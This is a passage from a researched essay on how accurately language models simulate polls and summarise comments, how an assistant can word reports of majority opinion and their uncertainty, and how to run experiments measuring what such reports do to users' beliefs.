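| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors on the first two are about what a real poll of 1,000 people would have from chance alone. Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, and party loyalty predicts most people's answers. The model had much less relevant information about Venezuela, where events happened after its training ended.

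This limits how useful a model's estimate is in place of a missing poll. The estimates are best on questions that already have plenty of polls, which an assistant could look up instead. A question about a local congestion charge is more like those in the bottom half of the table, where the estimates are less accurate.

Increasing the number of simulated citizens from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real random sample, ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error by about two-thirds. A large number of simulated respondents is therefore almost no evidence of accuracy, and an assistant should never present it as a sample size.

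The strongest favourable result comes from researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that they compared a synthetic audience from the company Electric Twin with seven online sources of survey respondents, using 7,755 people in the UK. On most questions, the synthetic results fell within the range of the human ones. Electric Twin paid for the study, and both authors hold shares in the company.

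Falling within the range of the human sources is a demanding test only if that range is narrow, and those sources differed by as much as 20 points on voting intention. Weighting for age, education and similar characteristics did remove more than 80% of the differences. The questions also covered familiar topics such as household finances, grocery shopping and social media. Verasight's simulation did well on familiar questions too, so the study and Verasight's tests may both be right. The 20-point gap is probably the more important finding for an assistant that relies on real polls, and it is a good reason to compare more than one poll.

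Models stronger than any in these tests now exist, and some of the errors have probably shrunk, though progress has been uneven. In Verasight's 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were less accurate than the older and much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. No model can learn from its training what people think of later events, so an assistant needs to search for opinions on recent events.

### Close overall, wrong underneath

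In Verasight's 2026 test, errors were much larger within political parties than for the whole population: 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated Democrats were less left-leaning than real Democrats and the simulated Republicans less right-leaning than real Republicans, so the two errors partly cancelled in the total.

Suppose half of a city's residents drive to work and half don't, and that 30% of the drivers and 80% of the others support the congestion charge. Overall support is 55%. A model that pulls its estimate for each group towards the middle might put support at 42% among drivers and 68% among everyone else. The total is still 55%, but both group estimates are off by 12 points, and the deep split between drivers and non-drivers looks mild. An assistant that reported only the total would be right because the two errors happen to cancel,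 but it would be badly wrong if a user asked what other drivers think.

Simulated polls also tend to miss people who don't know what they think. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer as each of 1,500 real respondents to a June 2025 survey. The simulation put Trump's approval at 39%, close to the survey's 42%. But on limiting local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, 28% of the real respondents were in favour, 43% were against and 29% didn't know. The simulated figures were 59%, 41% and 0%.

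Excluding undecided people doesn't correct the estimate. Among real people with an opinion, 39% were in favour, so the simulation showed the wrong side ahead by a wide margin.

Part of the reason is how developers ask the model. Morris instructed the model to give the most likely answer for each person. Imagine 1,000 people who each have a 43% chance of opposing the change, a 28% chance of supporting it and a 29% chance of not knowing. The most likely answer for every one of them is to oppose it, so a model that predicts each person as well as possible will report 100% opposition. Asking for the chance of each answer avoids this problem, which helps explain why direct estimates did better for Gong and colleagues.

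Newer models also predict too few neutral answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports how three models predicted 340 Americans' answers to a 2022 survey question on whether vaccines are safe. Of the respondents, 70% agreed, 26% chose the neutral option and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree and 5% would be neutral, and Gemini 3 Flash predicted that 1% would be neutral. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude were both right that most people agreed, but GPT-5.4-mini missed the 4% who disagreed and Claude predicted more than eight times their actual share.

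Huang and Lee also compared the language models with a simple statistical model that used the same six facts about each person, including age, education and party. The statistical model matched individual answers more closely in four of six comparisons across two vaccine questions. All three language models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on vaccine safety. Together with the similar result from Gong and colleagues, this suggests that a conservative user who asks what other conservatives think will get a less accurate estimate than a liberal user who asks what other liberals think.

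### Opinions and guesses about opinions

A model can also predict what people believe about one another. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) tested whether models could predict people's guesses about how many others would give 1% of their income to help address climate change. The guesses came from surveys conducted in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, people guessed that only 43% of others would give the money, while 69% said they would give it themselves.

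The table shows the average error in percentage points, first when the model received only a country's name and then when it also received the share of people there who were willing to pay.

| Model | Country name only | With actual willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The true figure helped two of the models and hurt the other two, which gave it too much weight. All four did worse in countries that were poorer or had less internet access, presumably because they were trained on less text from those countries. In a separate comparison, Claude was given all the available information about each country, and its error was about 4.6 points, roughly the same as that of two standard statistical models.

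None of this shows how well the models would have estimated the 69% who actually support it. An assistant might confuse that figure with the 43% people perceive. People write a great deal about what they assume others think, so a model that learned from "nobody will pay for this" might report the 43% as public opinion and repeat the public's mistake to its users. Researchers could test for this by asking a model for both figures in the same country and checking whether its estimate of actual support drifts towards the perceived one.

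### Summaries of comments and reviews

When a user pastes in 400 comments, the assistant has all the evidence it needs, so errors come from how it reads them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that AI-written summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. For example, a positive review might become neutral.

The researchers also tested whether this affects purchases. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that participants said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading the original review. The gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as customers being 32% more likely to buy.

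That effect is much larger than an ordinary summary would have. The study had only 70 participants, and the researchers had looked for extreme cases, such as clearly negative reviews that became positive, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. In an earlier version of the research, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, 2025) had four small, older models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

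Three of the four models changed the sentiment of about 15% of the reviews, and the fourth changed 34.5%. Another AI model judged the sentiment, so some of these changes may be its misreadings. The models also summarised one review at a time, and some of these errors might cancel out when a model summarises hundreds together.

An assistant's errors in classifying comments won't cancel out if they mostly go one way. Suppose 208 of 400 comments (52%) support a congestion charge. If the assistant misreads a tenth of the supportive comments as opposed and reads the rest correctly, it will count 187 in favour (47%) and report the wrong majority. Errors that are equally likely in both directions are less harmful because they make a majority look smaller than it is but, on average, don't reverse it.

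Summaries can also give extra weight to views that many people express in the same words. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries overrepresent fake reviews because the summaries pick out common themes, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. Copies of a campaign letter sent by 250 people would have the same advantage over letters that 150 residents each wrote themselves.

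A preference for common themes is also likely to exclude minority views, especially when the people who hold them express them differently. If twelve disabled residents each describe a different problem with the charge, a summary might mention none of them, even though together they raise the most serious objection. A comment's position may also matter. Alessa and colleagues found that about 6% of summaries noticeably favoured the beginning of the text, and one of their more successful fixes was to summarise the beginning, middle and end separately and then combine the results.

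An assistant can avoid several of these problems by counting the comments before it summarises them. It can label each comment as for, against, mixed or unclear, group the duplicates, and calculate the totals from the labels. The user can then check a few dozen labels against the comments, which isn't possible if the assistant only reports that "most people were opposed". A separate search for points that only a few people made would keep the twelve disabled residents' views in the answer without presenting them as the majority's.

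## Wording the report and its uncertainty

An assistant that reports majority opinion should say how opinion splits, whose opinion it is, and when and how a pollster measured it. It should avoid presenting popularity as a reason to agree. When opinion is nearly evenly split, "most people support it" can be true but misleading, because it suggests a larger and more certain majority than the poll found.

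No experiment appears to have compared different wordings of an assistant's report of majority opinion. The closest evidence comes from research on official statistics, election forecasts, expert opinion and AI answers about other subjects.

### What to include and what to cut

Suppose the city's university polls residents about the congestion charge. (The university, the poll and all the figures for this city are invented.) An assistant with room for a full answer could write:

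> The city university polled 1,000 adults in the city from 3 to 9 November and found that 52% supported a weekday charge for driving into the centre, 41% opposed it and 7% were unsure. The poll measured how popular the charge is, but not whether it would work.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Share | 52% and 80% both become "most" |
| Population | The user takes a statewide poll for a poll of the city |
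| Date | The user can't tell whether the poll came before a change to the plan |
| Question | Support for one version of the charge looks like support for any version |
| Undecided group | The user assumes that the other 48% are all opposed |
| Source | The user can't check the figure or judge who produced it |
| Line between popularity and merit | The user takes support as evidence that the charge would work |

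Most answers only have room for a shorter version, such as "In a November poll, 52% of city residents supported the charge and 41% opposed it." This keeps the share, the population and the month, and the user can work out that 7% took neither side. The assistant can leave out the line about merit if the user only asked what people think, and can put the exact question, the sample size and the pollster's name behind a link.

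Many users won't open the link, though. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This*. The users valued sources but admitted they might not check them, for example when in a rush. Anything that changes the meaning of the figure therefore belongs in the answer itself. If the university asked about a charge that would pay for new buses, the assistant should mention the buses even in a one-sentence answer.

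### Why 52% is not quite "most people"

The 52% has sampling error, because a different sample of 1,000 residents would have given a slightly different result. For a simple random sample, the standard error is the square root of 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 3.1 points, so true support could plausibly be between 49% and 55%.

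We can also estimate the chance that a majority really supports the charge. If every level of support seemed equally likely before the poll (a flat prior), the plausible values for true support after it form a bell curve centred on 52%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The 50% mark is about 1.27 standard deviations below the centre, so about 90% of the curve lies above 50%, which means there is about a 90% chance of a true majority.

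That calculation treats sampling as the only source of error. If the real error is twice as large, the 50% mark is 0.63 standard deviations below the centre, and the chance that a majority supports it falls to about 74%. An assistant that says "most people support it" would then be wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

"Most" also exaggerates the size of the majority. Language Log's *Most examples* quotes one reader who wouldn't call 51% "most" but would accept about 60% to 75%, and another who would accept anything over half. When writers use "most" for a known percentage, that percentage is most often about 80% to 85%, according to Shape of Code, a blog that summarises research on large collections of text. If a user takes "most" to mean at least 60%, the statement has a less than 1% chance of being true, even with the doubled error.

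### How far real polls miss

The doubled error comes from *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, in which Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with election results. The polls were taken in the last three weeks before 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. Their typical error was about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 7 points, twice what most pollsters reported.

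The extra error arises because some people never respond, some are missing from the pollster's list, some misunderstand the question, and pollsters misjudge who will vote. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, found similar excess error in 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025. About 23% missed the gap between the candidates by more than their theoretical margin of error, when only 5% should have.

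A larger sample hardly helps, because it reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the university polled 10,000 residents instead of 1,000 and still found 52% support. If the other errors stayed the same size, the chance of a true majority would rise only from 74% to about 76%. Averaging several polls has a similar limit because it doesn't remove the error they share, which Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate at about 1.5 points on average for polls of the same election.

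Doubling is a rough rule even for elections. Polls for governor had a typical error of 3.9 points, about twice the 1.9 expected from sampling alone, but state-level presidential polls had an error of only 2.5. If the congestion charge poll had the same ratio of actual error to sampling error as the presidential polls, the chance of a majority would be about 83%. Raphael Nishimura points out, in a comment discussed in *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), that small, carefully designed random samples can have less total error than huge samples of volunteers.

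A poll of all residents avoids one source of error because the pollster doesn't have to guess who will vote. But question wording may matter more for a policy than for a choice between named candidates, and there is rarely a referendum to check the result against. The 74% is therefore a reasonable basis for caution about a close poll, but it isn't a precise estimate.

### Ranges cost less trust than vague warnings

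An assistant can express uncertainty with a range ("52%, probably between 46% and 58%") or just say that the figure is uncertain. Ranges seem better because they reduce trust less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in four online experiments with 4,249 people, on subjects such as unemployment and migration. A range reduced trust in the number by about 0.15 SD and had almost no effect on trust in the source. Saying that the number was uncertain and could be higher or lower reduced trust in the number by 0.55 SD and trust in the source by 0.21 SD.

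They also ran an experiment with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered the figure less certain than those who saw no range, but they didn't trust it measurably less. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect on how certain the figure seemed, which matches the online results.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while a warning of uncertainty without numbers could lower trust in both. Some earlier studies in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers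 and science* found that ranges made a source seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of people, but dishonest or incompetent to between 8% and 20%.

Lower trust isn't always a bad result, since someone who thought a poll figure was exact should trust it a little less after learning that it isn't. The more serious problem is that readers may not notice how much uncertainty there is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not clearly change. So an assistant should also say what a range means for the user's question, for example "so supporters may or may not be a majority".

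### Percentages that readers mix up

If an assistant says "There is a 90% chance that a majority supports the charge," some users would probably take it to mean that 90% of people support it.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race that gave a candidate's expected share of the vote, chance of winning, or both. People who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. People who read the equivalent chance of winning, 87%, expected 64.6% of the vote.

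When asked for both the vote share and the chance of winning, 38% of participants gave the same number for each. This somewhat overstates how many confused the two, because 17% of participants answered 50 to both, which is reasonable for a tied race. The confusion is clearer among participants who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% of whom gave almost exactly that number as the vote share.

Half of the people who saw a vote share but not a probability of winning also saw a 2-point margin of error. The margin made no difference to their judgements or their certainty, which is another reason to explain what a margin means instead of only printing it.

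Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which 1,171 people could pay $1 to vote for their team. People voted less often when the stated chance of winning was further from even, but the projected vote share had no detectable effect. An assistant that reports each side's chance of winning a referendum might therefore discourage some users from voting.

A confidence score for the whole answer is another percentage that readers can misread, and "52% support it (85% confidence)" would be especially confusing. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a score was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or a sign that the AI had already checked its work. In an experiment with 5,151 Americans, answers with a percentage score also received the lowest initial trust, though the differences were small and disappeared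 once people learned whether the answer was correct.

Marking uncertainty in finer detail can have side effects too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made people agree with an AI more, and that marking it on the relations between pieces of information made them click fewer links and search the web less. For a poll, a range next to the figure is simpler.

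### Detail and confidence in AI answers

The way an AI system words an answer can change what people believe as well as how far they trust it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 American adults to rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI-written response to each.

The researchers varied how much detail the responses gave and how confident they sounded. Low-detail responses had one source and one key fact, while high-detail responses had at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("might"), neutral or assertive ("undoubtedly").

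| | Factual claims | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the AI's position | 15.4 points | 10.9 points |
| Agreed with the AI's position before reading it | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Agreed afterwards | 80.0% | 65.2% |

People moved further on factual claims (15.4) than on opinions (10.9). But the AI was always right about the factual claims, while on opinions it took the participant's side half the time, so the difference could partly reflect the quality of the answers.

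Wu and colleagues estimated the effects of tone and detail across both tasks together. Neutral answers moved people by 15.6 points, assertive answers by 13.2 and hedged answers by 10.6. High detail added about 3.7 points. People moved away from the AI's position in about 23% of cases after a hedged answer, compared with about 18% after a neutral or assertive one. These pooled results can't show whether tone or detail affects opinions differently.

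A full majority report could be more persuasive than "most people support it" because it has more detail. But the extra detail in this experiment was evidence for the AI's position, whereas a poll's date is not a reason to support the charge. Confidence also differs, because an assistant can be sure that the poll found 52% but unsure whether a majority supports the charge. Stating the poll result in a neutral tone and giving a range for true support would express both.

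Warren and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of how an assistant words agreement. One version of their chatbot said that plant experts agreed on how to care for a snake plant, while another said that few sources gave the same instructions and told the user to check elsewhere. Across this and three other ways of signalling confidence, people rated high-confidence answers only 0.15 points more accurate than low-confidence ones on a five-point scale. The effect did not differ measurably between the four, so a vague "experts agree" probably had a small effect too. However, the question was about houseplants, and the advice to check elsewhere appeared only in the low-confidence version.

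### Choosing a format

A figure is usually better than "most", because users could misjudge how large a majority "most" means. If a user hears "most" as 80% when the figure is 52%, the 28-point difference would raise the user's own support by almost 4 points, at the rate in the American experiment with random poll figures. Random poll figures and statements about "most Americans" have both changed opinions, but in separate experiments, so we can't tell from them which format has more influence. Oktar and Lombrozo note that the format in which a scientific consensus is reported affects how confident people are in its extent, but no one seems to have tested whether users remember "52%" better than "most".

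The full split can also support a firmer conclusion than the majority share alone. If residents divide 52% to 48%, "a majority supports it" and "more people support it than oppose it" are the same claim, with a 74% chance of being true under the doubled error. If they divide 52% to 41%, as in the university's result, the chance that supporters outnumber opponents is about 97%, while the chance that they are a majority is still 74%. That is a good reason to give both shares, though it is an open question whether the extra numbers help users or confuse them.

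Adding one reason from each side can make a lopsided split look closer, even to people who have the exact numbers. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told all participants how many experts were on each side of several issues. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* gives the example of a carbon tax, which 93 experts thought would be effective and two did not. People who read the comments distinguished less sharply between issues on which experts nearly all agreed and issues on which they were divided.

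Those were experts, and the same may not hold for residents. But an assistant that lists one argument for and one against after reporting a 90–10 poll risks the same distortion. It could repeat the percentages next to the arguments, or say that it chose the arguments for their content, not their popularity. With a 52–41 split, giving one argument from each side would distort much less. A user deciding what to think also needs the arguments more than the percentages.

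There is little evidence on whether the majority opinion should come before or after the arguments. When Westwood and colleagues showed people both the chance of winning and the vote share, putting the chance first made their judgements slightly more extreme. In the experiment with search summaries, a summary at the top of the page had more influence than one in the middle, but the difference was clear only for summaries of harms. Both results suggest that information has more influence when it comes early, but neither study tested a report of majority opinion. If the user asked what people think, the majority opinion should come first because it answers the question. If the user is deciding what to support and also wants to know what others think, putting the majority opinion after the arguments at least lets them consider the arguments first.

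### When caution hides a clear majority

An assistant that hedges every poll could make a strong majority sound doubtful. Vague warnings lower trust, and hedged answers moved people less in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Clear statements can help. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising the broad expert consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers.

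The amount of hedging should depend on the result. The table assumes a random sample of 1,000 and a flat prior, as in the 52% example. Nobody has tested the suggested wordings.

| Support in the poll | Chance of a true majority, sampling error only | Chance with twice that error | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 90% | 74% | "About half, perhaps slightly more" |
| 55% | 99.9% | 94% | "Probably a small majority" |
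| 60% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | "A clear majority, about six in ten" |
| 76% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | "About three in four" |

When 60% or more of respondents hold a view, polling error is no longer a good reason to doubt that it is the majority view. The poll may still have covered the wrong people, be out of date or have asked about a different policy. An assistant can deal with those risks by stating the population, date and policy, and it doesn't need to add a general warning about polls. For example, it could say, "In March, 76% of voters in the state supported a charge that would pay for buses."

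### Three answers, rewritten

To the question "What do most residents think?", a poor answer is "Most people support the charge, although polls are uncertain." A better one is:

> More residents support a weekday charge to drive into the centre than oppose it, but supporters may not be a majority. In a November poll of 1,000 adults in the city, run by the city university, 52% were for the charge, 41% against and 7% unsure. Allowing for the usual errors in polls, support is probably between 46% and 58%.

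The new first sentence replaces "most people" with a comparison that the poll supports much more strongly. "Adults in the city" identifies whose opinion it is, and the month shows how recent it is. The description of the charge makes clear what people were judging. The three shares show how close opinion is and how many people are undecided. A range replaces the vague warning, which would probably have reduced trust more and given less information. The last sentence lets the user look up the poll. There are no arguments about traffic because the user didn't ask for any.

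To "Should I support it?", a poor answer is "Most residents support it, so it is probably a good idea. Supporters say it would cut traffic, while opponents say it is unfair." The assistant could instead write:

> That depends mainly on whether you think less traffic is worth charging people to drive. According to the council's study, there would be about 15% fewer cars in the centre on weekdays. People who drive to work there and have no good bus route would lose the most. The council plans to spend the money on buses, which would help some of them but probably not those who work nights. I can also tell you what local polls show.

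This version leaves out the majority and the "so" that presented popularity as evidence of merit. It begins with the value judgement the user has to make, then replaces "supporters say" with a sourced estimate and "unfair" with a description of who would lose. It includes the plan for the revenue because that affects both the benefits and the fairness of the charge. The offer at the end lets the user choose whether to see the polls. If the user accepts, the assistant can give the figures from the first answer and add that they show how popular the charge is, not whether it would work.

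When the resident asks "Will it pass?", a poor answer is "There is a 74% chance that a majority supports it, so it will probably pass." A better answer is:

> The charge will probably pass. The council decides, and 14 of its 25 members say they will vote for it in March. At least two of them would have to change sides for it to fail. A November poll found 52% of residents in favour and 41% against, so those councillors are under little obvious pressure from voters to switch.

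The new answer omits the 74% because it describes public opinion, not the council's vote, and a user could easily read it as 74% support or a 74% chance of passing. The answer instead states who decides and how they plan to vote. It expresses the uncertainty as something the user can watch for, namely two councillors changing sides. The poll matters only through its effect on councillors, so it comes last, without the undecided group or the exact question. In a binding referendum, the poll would come first, and the assistant would need figures for likely voters, since 52% of all adults may not be 52% of voters.

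## Testing how an assistant's reports affect users

To find out how a majority report affects users' beliefs, a developer has to give some users an answer that includes the report and others the same answer without it, then compare how the two groups' beliefs change after reading. Asking users whether the report influenced them doesn't work, because people misjudge this. Developers should first check the assistant's answers without users, which is much cheaper.

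The design advice comes from research on survey experiments and clinical trials, and most of the evidence on self-reports comes from research on polls, not AI assistants.

### Four versions of one answer

Every participant asks the same question about a real policy, such as a congestion charge in their own city, and reads the same prewritten arguments. Only the end of the answer differs. (The figures here are invented, but a real test would use a real poll.)

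| Group | What follows the arguments |
|---|---|
| No majority | A neutral fact of similar length, such as the date of the council's vote |
| Majority | "In a November poll, 64% of adults in the city supported the charge." |
| Majority with uncertainty | The same sentence, then "Allowing for the usual errors in polls, support is probably between 58% and 70%." |
| Pollster | The same sentence as in the majority group, but in a box with the pollster's name on it |

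Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of mentioning the majority. The third group shows whether stating the uncertainty changes that effect, and the fourth shows whether the same figure has more influence when it comes from an assistant.

The neutral fact is included because any extra message might have an effect, which was a problem in the German climate experiment. The arguments have to be prewritten because a chatbot told to mention the majority would probably change its arguments too. A developer who wants live conversations can have software add the sentence after the model writes its answer.

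Before reading the report, participants rate their own support for the charge from 0 to 100, say how sure they are, and guess what share of the city supports it, with a small payment for an accurate guess. They answer the same questions right after reading and again a few weeks later. The question about confidence is separate because a report could make a supporter surer of their view without changing their rating of 80.

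Accurate figures require no deception. Invented figures can be further from what participants expect, which makes an effect easier to detect, but researchers then have to tell participants the truth. Telling them immediately spoils the follow-up measurement, and waiting leaves them with a false belief for weeks, perhaps through a real vote. Researchers should therefore use invented figures only in single-session tests. After the debriefing, they should ask participants to estimate the level of support again to check that the correction worked.

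### Why each user should see only one version

Showing every participant both versions would need fewer participants, but the first version can affect answers to the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that averaging over the two orders gives the right estimate only if this carryover is, on average, equally large in both orders.

That is very unlikely here. A user who has read "64% support it" still knows this when they see the version without the figure, while a user who sees that version first has no figure to remember. Suppose the report raises support by 3 points and users remember it perfectly. People who see the majority second will show a difference of 3 points, and people who see it first will show none. The average is 1.5 points, half the true effect.

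Testing for carryover after an experiment is not a reliable safeguard. When Liu and Zhang simulated carryover in real experimental data by subtracting 0.20 scale points from one group's second answers, the standard test didn't detect it. They still recommend showing people both versions when researchers have good reason to expect equal carryover.

### How many people the experiment needs

An effect of 0.1 SD is a sensible target, since several effects in the poll experiments were about that size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size:

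people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Asking for opinions beforehand reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in final answers comes from people's initial opinions. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, adjust for this by multiplying the number by one minus the square of the correlation between the first and second answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so each group needs about 565 people.

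Asking the first question may also shrink the effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no such distortion and recommended asking it. But Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six classic experiments with 13,163 Americans and found effects about 20% smaller on average when people answered more than once. They still recommend the method for most purposes because it makes estimates much more precise. In the experiments that gave each person only one version, the typical standard error fell by 41%, about what a correlation of 0.8 would produce.

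| First question | Correlation | Effect as measured | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | n/a | 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.1 SD | 565 |
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.08 SD | 883 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 SD | 1,177 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.08 SD | 1,840 |

I would plan for 883 rather than 565.

The result in the last row is worse than if no first question were asked. If asking the first question shrinks the effect by a fifth, it helps only when the correlation is above 0.6.

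The correlation between baseline and follow-up answers will probably be lower when the follow-up is weeks later. Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 across 20 health trials with follow-ups from one week to two years, though political opinions may be steadier than patients' reports of their health. Some participants will also drop out, as 28% did in the German survey. With a correlation of 0.6 and the same dropout rate, each group would have to start with about 1,400 people to detect an effect of 0.1 SD at the follow-up, or about 5,600 if the effect had faded to half that size. The follow-up is therefore more useful for measuring second-order beliefs, where the effects are larger.

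The choice of policy matters as much as the number of people, because users without a report still have some idea of what others think. In the American experiment with random poll figures, 0.1 SD was about 3.3 points of support. At the rate found there, a reported figure would have to differ from what users believed by about 24 points to have that effect. If users are wrong by only 5 points, the expected effect is about 0.02 SD, and each group would need some 13,000 people even with the first question. Researchers should therefore pick policies on which people badly misjudge public opinion. People in the study of 96 controversies were off by about 25 points on average, so such policies aren't rare.

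The comparisons with the uncertainty and pollster groups are even harder. If stating the uncertainty removed a quarter of a 0.1 SD effect, detecting the difference would take about 9,000 people per group. These comparisons should therefore rely mainly on users' guesses about others' opinions and their confidence in those guesses.

### When the average doesn't move

As with the Polish voters, opposite shifts can cancel out. If supporters of the charge move up by 4 points and equally many opponents move down by 4, the average stays the same and the change shows up only in a wider spread of opinion. But the spread would barely change if the shifts depended on something unrelated to people's opinions, such as whether they had guessed the level of support too high or too low.

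The researchers should therefore plan three breakdowns in advance:

- **Prior opinion.** Supporters, opponents and undecided people may react differently. If opponents move away from a supportive majority, the cause could be reactance, or they may distrust the people in the poll.
- **Strength of conviction.** The poll experiments suggest that people who are unsure will move most.
- **Prior estimate of support.** Someone who guessed 40% has a reason to become more favourable on hearing 64%, and someone who guessed 80% doesn't. If both move up equally, they are probably reacting to the mention of a majority and not to the figure.

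All three ways of dividing people must use answers they gave before seeing the report. Dividing them by whether they later remembered the figure would undo the random assignment, because the report affects who remembers it. Each subgroup must also be compared with the same kind of people who saw no majority figure, since people with extreme first answers tend to give milder ones the second time whatever they read.

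Comparing effects between subgroups requires many more participants. Detecting a 0.1 SD difference between the effects on two equal halves of the sample takes four times as many participants as detecting a 0.1 SD average effect, or about 2,260 per group with a correlation of 0.8.

### Why asking users isn't enough

If a developer asks users whether a report changed their minds, their answers may be inaccurate. *Perceived Versus Actual Polling Effects* (2018) had 308 people evaluate political candidates before and after seeing a poll, then compared the actual changes with the changes people perceived. People tended to underestimate how much their own evaluations had changed and overestimate how much other people's had.

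*Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025) reports two further studies, in which a total of 1,001 people took part in two waves of a survey. People underestimated a poll's effect on them when the poll had weakened their existing attitude, but not when it had reinforced that attitude. This was true of both bandwagon and underdog effects.

If the same applies to assistants, residents who oppose the charge less after hearing "64%" will tend to understate the change, while supporters who become firmer will report theirs more accurately. A developer who relied on these self-reports would conclude that majority reports mostly reinforce what users already think.

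Some of the apparent underestimation may be noise, because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Still, Jordan and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger sample. Among people whose answers changed, only 39% correctly reported the direction of the change, half said their view had stayed about the same, and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction.

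People can also report changes that never happened. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a pollster asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that people often answer such questions by reporting how much they support a candidate instead of how their support changed. Many of those voters probably meant that they supported Moore despite the allegations.

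Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what their opinion is now and then what it would have been without the information. This was more accurate in their experiments, but it still measures what people believe about the effect. Developers can use it to learn whether users feel pushed, and run a randomised comparison to measure whether the information changed their opinions.

### Deliberation as a standard for good influence

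An experiment can show that a report changes opinions without showing whether the change is good. *DeliberationBench* proposes judging an AI system's influence by comparing it with a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Randomly sampled citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again.

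The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

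On average, people who discussed the topic changed their answers by 0.94 points out of 10 on the general political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These figures count movement in either direction, so they include ordinary inconsistency in how people answer. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

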